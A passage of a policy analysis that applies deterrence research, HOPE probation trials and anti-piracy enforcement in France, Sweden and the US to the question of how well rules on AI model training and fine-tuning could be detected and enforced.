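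Tyler also reports Raymond Paternoster's suggestion that a risk has little or no effect until people put it at around 30%. If that is right, a 5% chance would deter almost no one, however large the fine, unless people thought the chance was much higher. The figure is only a rough guide, and it is unlikely to be the same for a burglar as for a software engineer. But it shows that a calculation based on the formula alone could be far from what a rule would need in practice.

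Even when people perceive a risk, it tends to have a weak influence on their behavior. In a study of drug laws that Tyler cites, differences in perceived risk accounted for about 5% of the variation in drug use.

### Legitimacy as another reason to obey

Most people obey most laws without calculating their chances of arrest. Tyler argues that they obey largely because they see the authorities as legitimate, or entitled to make rules, and that this influences behaviour more than the threat of punishment does. People judge legitimacy mainly by whether the authorities let them state their case, apply rules consistently, explain decisions and treat them with respect. Tyler helped create the field he is summarising, but he says other researchers have often replicated the finding.

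Building legitimacy costs less than surveillance because people who consider a law legitimate tend to obey it even when nobody is watching. They are also more willing to report crimes, which would help an agency that has no other way of knowing what happens on home computers.

Punishment can undermine legitimacy. Some economists and psychologists have found that attaching a penalty to an action makes people weigh the penalty instead of considering their duty. Leaders who get poor results from punishment may then punish more harshly, having already lost the public's cooperation. Enforcement doesn't always have this effect. Tyler describes an experiment in which police trained in fair treatment patrolled high-crime areas in large numbers, and both reduced crime and gained legitimacy.

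A licence requirement for all fine-tuning would probably do badly by this standard, because hobbyists with harmless projects would see little reason for it. A narrower ban on a purpose most hobbyists already think is wrong could get more voluntary compliance without more investigators.

### Trials of quick, certain and mild punishment

Probation offers a more direct test of the certainty of punishment. Offenders on probation stay out of prison as long as they meet conditions such as not taking drugs. In Hawaii, Judge Steven Alm saw that probationers could break these conditions many times before anything happened, and then might go to prison for months or years. In 2004 he started a programme called HOPE, in which each violation was supposed to lead almost immediately to a few days in jail.

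HOPE begins with a hearing at which a judge explains the rules. Probationers then phone a hotline every weekday morning to find out whether they have a drug test that day. At first they take about six random tests a month, compared with one scheduled test a month on ordinary probation. Anyone who fails goes before a judge, usually within 72 hours. People who fail repeatedly must also enter drug treatment.

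A randomised trial began in 2007 with 493 eligible probationers. Bulman reports in *Hawaii HOPE* that after a year, 13% of drug tests in the HOPE group were positive, compared with 46% in the group on ordinary probation. The HOPE group also had less than half as many new arrests and received about half as many days of imprisonment. Hawken and Kleiman found that a harsher first punishment made no difference to compliance, and judges who had been giving longer jail terms came to accept this.

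More than 20 states had adopted similar programmes by 2015, before anyone had published a large replication. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage Over Conventional* (2018) describes a later trial that randomly assigned 1,504 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to HOPE or conventional probation. Straight Talk on Evidence gives the follow-up period as 21 months, so readers can compare the groups within each trial but not the percentages across trials.

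| Outcome | Hawaii, HOPE | Hawaii, ordinary | Four states, HOPE | Four states, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 21% | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% | 25% | 22% |
| Missed appointments | 9% | 23% | 30% | 44% |

The large reduction in arrests didn't reappear, and 28% of the HOPE group had new convictions, compared with 26% of the others. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that evaluates such programmes, rates this one ineffective. Poor implementation doesn't obviously explain these results, since the site reports that every location met a 60% standard on at least nine of 11 essential features.

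Part of the explanation may be that HOPE replaced ordinary probation in Hawaii, which had been very lax. The researchers who ran the four-state trial stressed that results depend on how a place already supervises people. Hawken and Kleiman had also warned in 2009 that other places might not have the same coordination between judges, police and probation officers, or staff as well trained.

In both trials, however, the programme improved some of the behaviour that officers were checking. HOPE probationers in the four states missed fewer appointments, and a small group who took drug tests after a year were less likely to test positive. *HOPE II* (Hawken, Kulick and colleagues, 2016) followed the original participants in Hawaii for 76 months and found an average of 0.91 new charges per person in the HOPE group and 1.12 in the comparison group. A gap at least that large would appear by chance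 about 9% of the time if the programme had no effect. Most of the gap came from drug charges, and the difference in property crime was small. Frequent checks and mild punishments seem to change the conduct that officers check, but not people's general willingness to break the law.

Hawken and colleagues also compared the perceived risk of punishment with the actual risk. Probationers thought that a violation was almost certain to be punished. Their officers put the chance at about 90%. The records showed about 65%, and the true rate was probably lower because officers didn't record every violation. Only 38 probationers answered the survey, so their estimate is uncertain. Still, it suggests that a programme with a reputation for strictness can deter violations even if it punishes them somewhat inconsistently.

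### Why a widely broken rule is hard to enforce

Hawken and Kleiman point out that high violation rates tend to sustain themselves. Officers and courts can handle only a limited number of cases, so each violation is less likely to be punished as the total rises.

Suppose an agency can punish 100 people a year for illegal fine-tuning. If 2,000 people break the rule, each has a 5% chance of punishment, just enough to deter the man in the first example. If 10,000 people break it, the chance falls to 1%, and he breaks it too. With the same agency and the same fine, violation could therefore be rare or widespread, depending on how many people were breaking the rule at the start.

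HOPE avoided this problem by starting with about 35 probationers and adding more as earlier participants learned to comply, reaching 1,500 after four years. A national rule on training would apply to everyone on the same day. The agency could start by enforcing it against one group or one kind of model, but many people already fine-tune models legally, so violations could be common from the start.

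### What surveys of software and media pirates show

For *An Application of Deterrence Theory to Software Piracy*, Higgins, Wilson and Fell (2005) surveyed 382 students at an American university. Students who thought detection was likely were less inclined to pirate software, but the severity of the penalty made no difference. Shame and the possibility that their families would find out also discouraged students, which fits Nagin's point about the social consequences of getting caught.

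Peace, Galletta and Thong surveyed 201 people for *Software Piracy in the Workplace* and found that the certainty of punishment, its severity and the price of the software all affected attitudes to copying software illegally. An employee with a career to protect may take a severe penalty more seriously than a student does, but the two surveys differ in too many ways to confirm that.

In *Explaining Digital Piracy*, Eisend (2019) combined the results of many earlier studies. He found that pirates were less averse to risk than other people, as Becker's model would predict. He also found that campaigns describing the risks looked more promising than appeals to support the industry. *Digital piracy through the lens of moral intensity and risk perception (2026)* surveyed 625 adults in the United States and 514 in Slovenia and found less piracy among people who thought it harmed society.

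These surveys are weaker evidence than the police experiments because they rely on what people say about themselves. Someone who often pirates without getting caught will also come to think that detection is unlikely, so the low perceived risk would be a result of the piracy rather than its cause. France's warnings to file-sharers and a 2009 Swedish law that made file-sharers easier to identify are better tests because they changed the actual risk.

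### How far the findings apply to training models

Most research on the certainty of punishment concerns street crime and police whom offenders can see. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as sentinels, through their presence. He finds only limited evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others, and doubts that better investigations do much to raise the risk of arrest. No police officer is present when someone fine-tunes a model at home, so a regulator would have to depend on investigation, for which the evidence of deterrence is weaker.

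Similarly, when German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Police presence had presumably done less to prevent fraud because fraud, like training an AI model at home, takes place out of sight.

HOPE is not a closer match to AI training enforcement. Its officers knew every participant by name and could demand a urine sample on any morning, whereas a regulator would not know who was training models. HOPE's methods would suit licensed developers or companies already under supervision much better than unknown hobbyists.

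Penalties might also fail to deter people who want to use a model in an attack, even if they keep thousands of hobbyists away from a dangerous kind of fine-tuning. Tyler reports that calculations of gain and loss do not usually drive or restrain terrorists, and that traditional deterrence has not been effective at ending terrorism, though he cautions that research on the subject is not well developed.

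A well-funded organisation is more likely to behave as Becker assumed. It plans months ahead, takes legal advice and can put a price on a penalty, so severity may matter more to it than to a burglar. Rahman's simulated network for exceeding California's threshold needed $3.8 billion of hardware. If a government could confiscate all of it, an organisation that expected to gain $500 million would need to see a chance of detection of about

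0.5 ÷ 3.8 ≈ 13%

before it gave up the plan.

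## Detecting a violation and identifying who did it

Required detection rates of 5% or 13% are useful only if investigators can reach them. BitTorrent makes the offence much easier to detect because anyone who joins the exchange can see it. Identifying the offender is harder, and since April 2026 a French court ruling has prevented the country's anti-piracy agency from completing its procedure without outside approval.

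### From a shared film to a name

A monitoring firm working for a film studio searches for files labelled with a film's title, downloads one and checks that it is the film. BitTorrent software identifies a file by a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Everyone exchanging a file with that fingerprint is exchanging the same film, so the firm has to check only one copy. The firm then joins the exchange and logs the other participants' IP addresses.

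*Quand Starlink se prend pour Hadopi* (Bernard, 2026) describes how Sam Guichelaar, a Dutch flight instructor, downloaded one episode of a television series over BitTorrent. Two days later his internet provider, the satellite company Starlink, emailed him a warning on behalf of Paramount, which owns the series. This kind of notice lists the IP address, the time, the protocol and the port, a number that helps distinguish customers who share an address. The provider looks up the customer and forwards the warning, without having to inspect anyone's traffic or give the studio the customer's name.

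Guichelaar said he had used BitTorrent for 24 years without receiving a notice, because Dutch providers refuse to forward them. The anti-piracy group BREIN once asked Ziggo, then the country's largest provider, to forward notices. A court in Utrecht ruled that Ziggo would first need authorisation, since linking an IP address to a name and postal address falls under EU data protection law. Starlink, however, bases its policy on American copyright law. Paramount's evidence was ordinary, so Guichelaar received a warning this time mainly because his provider was Starlink.

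In France, a public agency matches IP addresses to subscribers. Hadopi, created in 2009 and absorbed by the media regulator Arcom in 2022, ran the best-known three-strikes system, which the French call graduated response. Copyright holders send the agency the addresses they have logged, and it asks internet providers for the subscribers' names. According to the Conseil d'État's *Protecting copyright from piracy*, a subscriber gets one warning after the first detection and another, usually by registered letter, if detected again within six months. A further detection within a year can lead to prosecution.

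Arcom's *Les enjeux et les différents instruments de lutte contre le piratage* (2025) reports that copyright holders sent 2.3 million referrals in 2024, down from more than 14 million in 2018. Arcom pays providers for each identification and names these payments as one of the system's main costs.

### Errors, shared connections and private channels

Errors can occur at several points between logging an address and sending a letter. BitTorrent software finds other participants through lists, which may include addresses that have left the exchange or never shared anything. A careful firm therefore downloads a piece of the film from each address before logging it. If the firm's clock is a few minutes wrong, the internet provider may still name the next customer to receive that address. If even 1% of the French referrals in 2024 were wrong, that would be 23,000 mistakes.

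Even a correct match identifies only the person who pays for the connection. French law therefore punishes subscribers for failing to secure their connection, as the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net explains in *Hadopi (2009–2026)* (2026). The maximum fine is €1,500. If investigators can prove who shared the files, that person faces up to three years in prison and a €300,000 fine.

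In a 2025 Arcom survey, 39% of subscribers who had received a warning said they had secured their wifi, and 33% said they had set up parental controls. Many of them may have suspected that someone else had used their connection.

A training rule could likewise make the holder of a cloud account responsible for whatever anyone trains with it. Prosecutors would then not need to prove who started the job. But a severe penalty would be hard to justify for someone who may only have been careless with a password, and the analysis of deterrence suggests that a mild penalty deters people only if they are likely to be caught.

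Monitoring firms also can't see exchanges they can't join. When someone streams a film from a website, the other viewers don't learn their address. In 2009, 73% of French people who used illegal sources did so through peer-to-peer networks. By 2025 only 18% did, while 80% streamed or downloaded directly. Arcom's warning system can therefore now detect fewer than a fifth of the people who use illegal sources. Arcom attributes the decline in peer-to-peer use partly to its warnings and partly to faster connections, which made streaming practical.

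### The European limits on matching people with content

In 2019 La Quadrature du Net and three other associations challenged the decree governing the agency's database. They brought the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which asked the EU Court of Justice to interpret the relevant privacy law. The EU court replied on 30 April 2024.

The EU's Court of Justice accepted that a country may make internet providers keep every customer's identity and IP addresses, even to prosecute minor offences. But providers must keep these apart from each other and from records of traffic and location. The separation must be "genuinely watertight" (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), to stop anyone from combining the records into a profile of a customer's private life. The Conseil d'État's *Association La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2026) requires a secure and reliable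 computer system to maintain the separation, even when the provider links an address to a name. It also requires regular checks by a public authority other than the one requesting the data.

The EU court also limited what an agency may do with the names. Arcom's database lists a subscriber's name, addresses and telephone number with the title of the work and the name of the file on the subscriber's computer. Several titles together can reveal much more about a subscriber than a single title. *Piratage* (Musset, 2026) gives the example of sexual orientation.

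An agency may match the same person with pirated content twice, but it needs permission from a court or an independent administrative body before it does so a third time. That body must be separate from the agency, and it can't fully automate its review. The agency may act before getting permission only in a justified emergency. Officials may not trace people's browsing, and they may disclose what someone downloaded only to refer the case to a prosecutor. An independent body must also check regularly how reliably the system detects violations.

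Privacy campaigners thought this judgment was too lenient. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* points out that in 2020 the same court had called the indiscriminate retention of IP addresses a serious interference with privacy. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* also describes the judgment as a partial departure from the court's strict approach.

The French system nevertheless failed the more lenient test. On 30 April 2026 the Conseil d'État ruled that it breached EU law in two ways. No French law required providers to store the data separately for this purpose, and the decree let Arcom match a person with content for a third time without permission. The culture minister argued that the four main providers already stored the data properly, but the judges held that the law had to require them to do so. They ordered the prime minister to repeal the unlawful provisions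 and refused the culture minister's request for a 12-month delay.

Arcom may still send the first two warnings if it has established that the internet provider stores the data as EU law requires. It doesn't have to check this when the case may involve deliberate copyright infringement grave enough to count as serious crime. Until a new decree provides for independent permission, Arcom may not match someone with content for a third time, which it would need to do before referring most cases to a prosecutor. La Quadrature du Net, which has opposed the system since 2009, now calls it no more than "a giant spam machine".

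Rees (2026) reports in *Hadopi* that the prime minister had still not acted by September 2026, when the four associations returned to court. Musset adds that they want the judges to force the government to comply.

A new decree may not fully restore the threat of prosecution, even if it creates a body to give permission. If a match would allow precise conclusions about someone's private life, that body could permit it only when the evidence pointed to serious crime. Failing to secure a connection is a minor offence, so Arcom might often be unable to get permission in the cases legislators designed the system for.

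A European agency that matched people with the models they trained would probably face similar objections. Someone may fine-tune a model on private messages, medical notes or political writing, all of which can reveal more than a film title. These rulings concern data held by internet providers and might not directly apply to a cloud company's records, but judges could extend the reasoning. A government would also have an incentive to classify illegal training as serious crime, because that would make it easier to identify suspects. It could defend that classification more easily for a model that helps people make weapons than for one that a hobbyist adapted without a licence.

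### What outsiders can see of home fine-tuning

Monitoring firms can detect illegal file-sharing by joining the exchange, which is itself the offence, but fine-tuning a model at home involves no exchange to join. The host of the original model may have a record of the downloader's address, but a popular open-weight model can have 3 million downloads a month, most of them for legal purposes. If one downloader in 1,000 later broke the rule, investigators would have to examine about 1,000 people to find each offender.

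Electricity use is even less informative. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so the 3.4-hour fine-tuning job described earlier would use

0.7 kW × 3.4 hours ≈ 2.4 kWh,

roughly as much as an electric oven uses in an hour or two. A gaming card would take longer, but an electricity company couldn't tell fine-tuning from an evening of video games.

A person who rents a chip leaves better evidence, because the cloud company usually has a payment record and knows when the chip was busy. Training also tends to keep chips steadily busy, whereas the load from answering customers' questions rises and falls with demand. But a steady load doesn't show what the training is for. A company that adapts a model to its own documents and a person who removes a model's safeguards may run almost identical jobs, and the cloud company would have to inspect the data or test the resulting model to tell them apart.

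Automatic monitoring would also produce many false alarms. Suppose that a cloud company runs a million jobs, of which 100 are illegal, and that its software flags 95% of the illegal jobs and 1% of the legal ones. It would flag 95 illegal jobs and 9,999 legal ones, so the share of alarms that were correct would be

95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

A BitTorrent fingerprint avoids this problem because it matches one particular file. No such fingerprint exists for a forbidden purpose.

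Investigators would learn about most home fine-tuning only if the person doing it published the model, used it in a way that attracted attention, or told somebody who reported it. People now openly publish thousands of models whose safeguards they have disabled, but many of these people would presumably stop, or hide their names, if the law forbade it.

### Tracing a published model to its origin

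Once a model is public, investigators can often work out which model it came from. The simplest method is to compare the two models' weights. Fine-tuning tends to change the weights only slightly, whereas models trained separately usually start from different random numbers, so their corresponding weights have little in common.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated lists. If fine-tuning adds changes whose total size is a fraction r of the original weights, in an unrelated direction, the similarity between the old and new models is

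1 ÷ √(1 + r²).

With r = 1%, this comes to 0.99995. For two unrelated random lists of 8 billion numbers, the similarity is typically about 0.00001. Real weights aren't perfectly random, but the difference between these two values is so large that an ordinary fine-tuned copy is easy to recognise.

Comparing models' weights becomes less reliable after very extensive training or deliberate changes to the weights. It doesn't work if someone trains a new model from scratch to imitate another model's answers, because the two need not share any weights. If the owner keeps the model on a server and only lets people ask it questions, investigators have to compare its answers with those of known models. This is weaker evidence because unrelated models often give similar answers.

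Even a certain match identifies only the original model, and any of the millions of people who downloaded that model could have altered it. Investigators would still need the name, payment details or IP address behind the account that published the altered version. An IP address would present the same difficulties as it does in file-sharing cases.

A developer could make violators easier to identify by giving each recipient a slightly different copy, as film studios do with preview copies for reviewers. If an altered version appeared later, the developer could look up who had received the copy it came from. This might work for a model shared with 50 research groups. It would be much less useful for one that anybody could download and pass on, since the person who first downloaded a copy might not be the one who altered it.

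### Volunteer runs and the missing off-switch

Decentralised pre-training is much easier to notice because its organisers have to attract contributors and, if they are start-ups, investors. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in venture capital. An agency could learn of an open run from its website and might join it as a contributor.

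Whether the agency could then identify the other contributors would depend on the network's design. If their computers exchanged updates directly, an investigator could log their IP addresses, much as a monitoring firm does on BitTorrent. If the updates went through a central server, the agency would need the server's records. Blockchain payments may be public, but the accounts don't have to carry anyone's name.

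Stopping the run could be harder than finding it. Most such networks still have a central server or an organisation that a regulator can act against. But in a true peer-to-peer network, as Kryś and colleagues describe it, new machines could join without anyone's approval, and the other participants would check their work using cryptographic proofs. If a machine failed, the others would continue and give its replacement the information it needed, so arresting one participant or seizing one machine would not end the run.

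Kryś and colleagues report that advocates of decentralised AI recognise this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution. They don't think publishing a model's weights creates the same problem, because anyone who wants to run a model on a large scale still needs specialised chips, which are usually in data centres where a government can intervene. A peer-to-peer network that also ran the finished model could remove that opportunity.

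Enforcers had a similar problem when systems without a central company replaced Napster. But training is more vulnerable than file-sharing in one respect, because it needs many powerful machines for weeks, whereas a film remains available as long as someone shares a complete copy. If fear of getting caught drove away enough contributors, the run could become too slow to finish, even though nobody could switch it off.

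### Large runs that an organisation tries to hide

A well-funded organisation has no need to recruit in public, but it does need a great many chips. To reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40% of their top speed, it would need

10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.4 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 29,000 H100s.

At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, those chips would cost roughly $900 million. If each needed 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, the run would draw about 41 megawatts. Kryś and colleagues estimate that 100 megawatts supplies about 80,000 households, so 41 megawatts would supply about 33,000.

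An electricity company would notice that demand in one building. If the organisation split the chips among 1,800 sites with 16 H100s each, each site would use about as much power as 18 households or a small business. But the network would need more chips in total, as Rahman's $3.8 billion simulation shows.

The organisation would still have to buy the chips, rent the sites and employ people to look after them. Suppose 200 people knew what the project was for and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it during a year. The chance that at least one would do so is

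1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The real figure could be much lower if the staff were loyal or afraid, or if most didn't know the purpose of their work. A hobbyist who told one friend would face a 1% risk on the same assumption.

An organisation could also split a training run across chips rented from several cloud companies. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, and it resembles splitting a large bank deposit to avoid a reporting rule. If the organisation divides a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP equally among four companies, each sees 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU threshold.

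Kryś and colleagues suggest that cloud companies might detect such a run from how much data a group of chips sends and which addresses it communicates with. The companies would probably have to share this information, because a customer's activity could look harmless to each one separately. Newer training methods make detection harder by reducing the traffic. The computers training INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues think an organisation could probably disguise the remaining traffic pattern.

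In 2025 they judged that work on checking customers' identities and monitoring what they run was moving too slowly to deal with the risk, though they were unsure how likely anyone was to try it. Investigators who later obtained all the companies' invoices could add up the computation. That might be enough to punish the organisation, but the model could already exist by then.

### How the three kinds of training compare with file-sharing

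Open decentralised pre-training is easier to detect than file-sharing because its organisers publicise it, although its contributors may be as hard to identify as file-sharers. A large hidden training run is harder to observe directly than a BitTorrent exchange, but only a few organisations could attempt one, and each would leave purchase records and employ people who knew about it. A government with access to those records would probably have a better chance of identifying the organisation responsible than Arcom has of proving who used a family's internet connection.

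Home fine-tuning is much harder to detect than BitTorrent use, and harder even than streaming, which involves a website throughout the film. If one offender in ten publishes the resulting model and investigators identify half of those who do, the overall chance of detection is 5%, the rate that deterred the man in the earlier example. But people who publish face a 50% risk, while everyone else faces almost none, including anyone who keeps a model secret until they use it in an attack.

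## Warning and punishing individuals: lawsuits and three-strikes systems

The American record industry threatened a small number of people with enormous damages, while France sent millions of mild warnings. Sweden made file-sharers easier to identify.

### The American lawsuits

In September 2003 the US record industry filed its first 261 lawsuits against individual file-sharers. By the end of 2008, when it gave up mass lawsuits, it had taken legal action against about 35,000 people. Most settled for a few thousand dollars. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per song for deliberate infringement, so the few people who went to trial risked far more. In 2009 a jury ordered Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman, to pay $1.92 million for 24 songs, although an appeals court later set the amount at $222,000. Another jury ordered Joel Tenenbaum, a Boston student, to pay $675,000 for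 30 songs.

Suppose that 20 million Americans shared music in those years. The chance of facing legal action was then

35,000 ÷ 20,000,000 ≈ 0.18%,

and if the usual settlement was $4,000, the expected cost was about $7 over five years.

The lawsuits still had an effect, probably because the verdicts made the news. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked more than 2,000 file-sharers for a study published in 2006. They found that the legal threats significantly reduced the amount of pirated music on offer but that a great deal remained, according to *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014). People who shared many files reacted much more strongly than people who shared few, according to *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014).

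That difference makes sense if light sharers thought the industry wasn't interested in them. *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010) reports that piracy fell after the industry announced its lawsuits and rose again after a later announcement that only major offenders were in danger. Pursuing the heaviest sharers reduces supply efficiently, but everyone else learns that they are fairly safe.

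### Sweden's law and its short-lived effect

On 1 April 2009, Sweden began letting copyright holders ask a court to order an internet provider to reveal the name behind an IP address. The court would do so only if the person had uploaded protected material or downloaded a lot of it. BitTorrent users upload while they download, so the law covered most file-sharers.

Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had no such reform. They estimate that over the first six months the law reduced internet traffic by 16% and increased music sales by 36%. In the 2010 version of their study, they assumed that piracy made up about half of all traffic. On that assumption, a 16% fall in traffic means that piracy fell by

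16% ÷ 0.5 = 32%.

The effects then disappeared almost completely. In the 2010 version, whose estimates differ slightly, traffic was about 22% lower than expected in the first three months, 14% lower in the next three and less than 2% lower in the three after that.

Adermon and Liang think weak enforcement probably explains why the effect faded. Five audiobook publishers asked for a customer's name on the day the law took effect, and film and music companies filed requests later that year. By October 2010 none of these cases had produced a name, because all had gone to appeal. Several internet providers had meanwhile started destroying the records that linked customers to IP addresses. People seem to have overestimated the risk at first and then lowered their estimates, as drivers did when they learned how few drunk drivers the police caught.

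Some of the initial fall in traffic may be due to the trial of The Pirate Bay's operators, whom a Swedish court convicted on 17 April, rather than to the law. The recovery in traffic is also hard to interpret, because legal streaming generates traffic too. In the 2010 version of Adermon and Liang's study, sales of digital music were still well above the expected level at the end of the year. They suggest that people who had tried a service such as Spotify kept using it out of habit. A brief scare may therefore have had a lasting benefit for some sellers, but only because pirates had an attractive legal service to move to. The same study found no significant effect on sales of cinema tickets or DVDs.

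### How the French system worked

France wanted a more routine way to enforce copyright than occasional court cases. The first version of its 2009 law would have let an agency, Hadopi, cut off a subscriber's internet access for up to a year. The Constitutional Council ruled that only a judge could do that, so parliament added a judicial stage.

Both warnings described the possible penalties and legal ways to get films and music (Giblin, 2014, *Evaluating Graduated Response*). After a third detection, a commission inside the agency examined the file and decided whether to send it to a prosecutor. A judge could then fine the subscriber. If too much time passed between detections, the subscriber went back to an earlier stage.

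Until July 2013 judges could also suspend a negligent subscriber's internet access for up to a month, during which the subscriber had to keep paying for it. The culture minister had predicted 1,000 disconnections a day. Courts ordered only one suspension, for 15 days, and according to Giblin it never took effect because the government abolished the penalty first.

The early trials involved ordinary internet users. A court in Belfort fined a man €150 over a Rihanna song, although his then-wife had admitted using the connection to download music. Another court found a subscriber guilty over a film but imposed no penalty because he hadn't fully understood the technology. A third acquitted the defendant because his notice had been sent too late. A fourth fined a defendant who didn't appear €600 and ordered the only suspension of internet access.

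### What the threat amounted to

By late 2013, Arnold and colleagues report, the agency had sent 2.4 million first warnings and 250,000 second warnings, and 54 cases had led to legal action. That is one action for every

2,400,000 ÷ 54 ≈ 44,000

first warnings. Even if every action had ended in the maximum fine, the expected fine for someone who received a first warning would have been

€1,500 ÷ 44,000 ≈ €0.03.

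This figure is too low, because cases lag behind warnings. Someone who received a first warning in the autumn of 2013 could not have reached court by December. Later totals reduce this problem. *Seven Years of Hadopi* (2017), by the file-sharing news site TorrentFreak, reports more than nine million first warnings, over 800,000 further warnings and 583 court decisions, of which 189 were criminal convictions. If all 583 decisions had led to the maximum fine, the fines would average about 10 cents per first warning.

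A persistent file-sharer faced a higher risk than these averages suggest, since many people stopped or escaped further detection. But even for people who had reached the second warning, the same totals give an expected maximum fine of only

€1,500 × 583 ÷ 800,000 ≈ €1.10.

Actual fines were often lower. TorrentFreak's *Hadopi Reports on Five Years of “Three Strikes” Piracy Measures* mentions fines of €300 for a persistent film pirate and for someone who distributed films or music before their release.

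The agency became more active over time. Hadopi (2018) reported sending 1,031 cases to prosecutors in the year to October 2018, and the number rose by nearly 70% in 2019. But over its first ten years the agency cost taxpayers €82 million, while courts imposed €87,000 in fines, according to TorrentFreak's *French Anti-Piracy Agency Generated €87,000 in Fines From €82m in Public Funding* (2020). That is about €940 of public money for each euro in fines. The agency says its main purpose was education, so fines are a poor measure of its success. The low total does indicate, however, that little punishment backed its threats.

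The shortage was in the third and last stage, where the agency never completed more than 64 reviews in a month up to August 2013, although it could send over 100,000 first warnings a month. According to official figures published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the commission decided against prosecution in nearly nine out of ten of the cases it reviewed.

The agency also couldn't monitor people more closely after warning them because, according to Arnold and colleagues, the law required monitoring to be random. Jean Berbinau and Patrick Waelbroeck simulated the system and recommended concentrating on the heaviest pirates and processing every report of infringement (Edition Multimédi@, 2017). France's data protection authority had limited each copyright organisation to 25,000 reports a day.

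### Similar systems elsewhere

Six other places adopted or planned systems of this kind. The table gives Giblin's account of the five that were operating by September 2013. Britain had passed a law in 2010, but arguments over who should pay had kept its system from starting.

| Country | What could happen to repeat offenders | Results by 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand (from 2011) | After three notices, a tribunal could order payment of up to NZ$15,000 | 13 decisions; the part meant as a deterrent ranged from nothing to NZ$600 |
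| South Korea (from 2009) | A minister could suspend accounts after three warnings, and a commission could recommend suspension | 468,446 warnings and takedown notices by the end of 2012; suspensions affected accounts such as file storage, not internet access |
| Taiwan (from 2009) | Providers had to threaten to end service after three infringements, but didn't have to do it | No reported suspensions |
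| Ireland (from 2010) | One provider, Eircom, could suspend access for a week after a third notice and for a year after a fourth | About 29,000 letters; roughly 100 customers at the one-week stage |
| United States (from 2013) | Large providers sent a series of alerts, then could slow the connection or restrict it for a time | No published figures |

The New Zealand system made copyright holders pay NZ$25 for each notice. The film industry refused to send any at that price, and the record industry sent only 2,766 in about the first eight months. In France, copyright holders paid for their own investigations but not for the warnings, and within weeks they were reporting at least 25,000 infringements a day. A fee discourages careless accusations, but it can also reduce reports so much that the system is barely used.

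Researchers at Waikato University studied customers of one New Zealand internet provider and found that peer-to-peer traffic fell by at least half after the country's three-strikes law took effect. A year later it was still well below its old level, but encrypted web traffic had grown sharply. The researchers suspected that people were now using foreign servers to download files for them. They warned that they had found only a correlation, at a single provider. The number of legal music services in New Zealand had also doubled around the same time.

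In Ireland, technical errors led Eircom to send notices to 391 customers who had done nothing to trigger them. The American system ended in 2017 after four years, and copyright holders continued to sue internet providers, as in Cox v. Sony.

### Whether the French system reduced piracy

The best evidence in its favour comes from Danaher and colleagues, who compared weekly iTunes sales in France with those in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium, using data from the four largest record companies for July 2008 to May 2011. French sales followed the same trend as sales in the other countries until March 2009, when the National Assembly began debating the law, and then moved above it. After that, the companies sold about 491,000 songs a week in France, 22% more than the 401,000 that Danaher and colleagues estimate they would have sold without the law. The estimated increase for albums was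 about 25%.

They also checked whether the most pirated genres had gained the most, as would be expected if the law worked by discouraging piracy. Sales of rap and hip hop rose by an estimated 30%, compared with 7% for a group of rarely pirated genres that included classical music and jazz. This pattern supports their explanation, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an equal rise in every genre.

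Record companies, which had an interest in the result, supplied the data. Their international federation, IFPI, paid Danaher to present the findings and write a non-technical version. The researchers disclosed this and say they worked independently. The study appeared in an academic journal.

A more serious objection is that sales rose in the spring of 2009, more than a year before the agency sent its first warnings in September 2010. TorrentFreak found a footnote in an early version of the study that compared the six months before and after those warnings and reported an estimated effect close to zero. The warnings therefore don't seem to have increased iTunes sales, and the rise must have come from publicity about the law or from something unrelated.

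Critics proposed several other explanations for the rise in French iTunes sales. *Le Monde* pointed to growing French interest in the iPhone, whose owners buy music from iTunes. Danaher and colleagues replied that ownership of Apple devices had grown about as fast in the comparison countries, and that Spain, where it grew fastest, had no corresponding rise in sales. TorrentFreak suggested that Spotify might have held back iTunes sales in some of the comparison countries, which would make French sales look stronger even if French behaviour hadn't changed.

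Giblin objects that the wider French music market kept shrinking, by 1% in 2009, 3.1% in 2010, 2.7% in 2011 and 2.9% in 2012. Total sales are a weak test, because a one-time rise in the spring of 2009 would mainly affect the 2009 figure, which was the smallest fall of the four. Digital sales were also only about a fifth of the French market in 2011, so a 22% increase in them would have added roughly 4% to total sales.

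According to Hadopi, few people received a second warning. The record industry cited the agency as saying that up to 95% of first warnings led to no second one. Hadopi's *Bilan d'activité 2019* gives a lower figure, with no repeat detected in 70% of cases. The rate may have fallen because the agency was processing more complaints, and so catching more repeat offenders, rather than because people had begun to ignore the warnings. TorrentFreak reported in 2015 that the agency was acting on about half of the complaints it received, a much larger share than in its early years.

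These percentages can't separate people who stopped from people who escaped detection. To show this, Giblin calculated how many second warnings the agency would have sent if nobody had changed their behaviour. She estimated from the early figures that the agency acted on about 12% of reported infringements, and used that as the chance that a person would receive another warning. By February 2013 it had sent about 1.6 million first warnings, so she expected

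1,600,000 × 0.12 ≈ 192,000

second warnings five months later. The actual number was 201,288.

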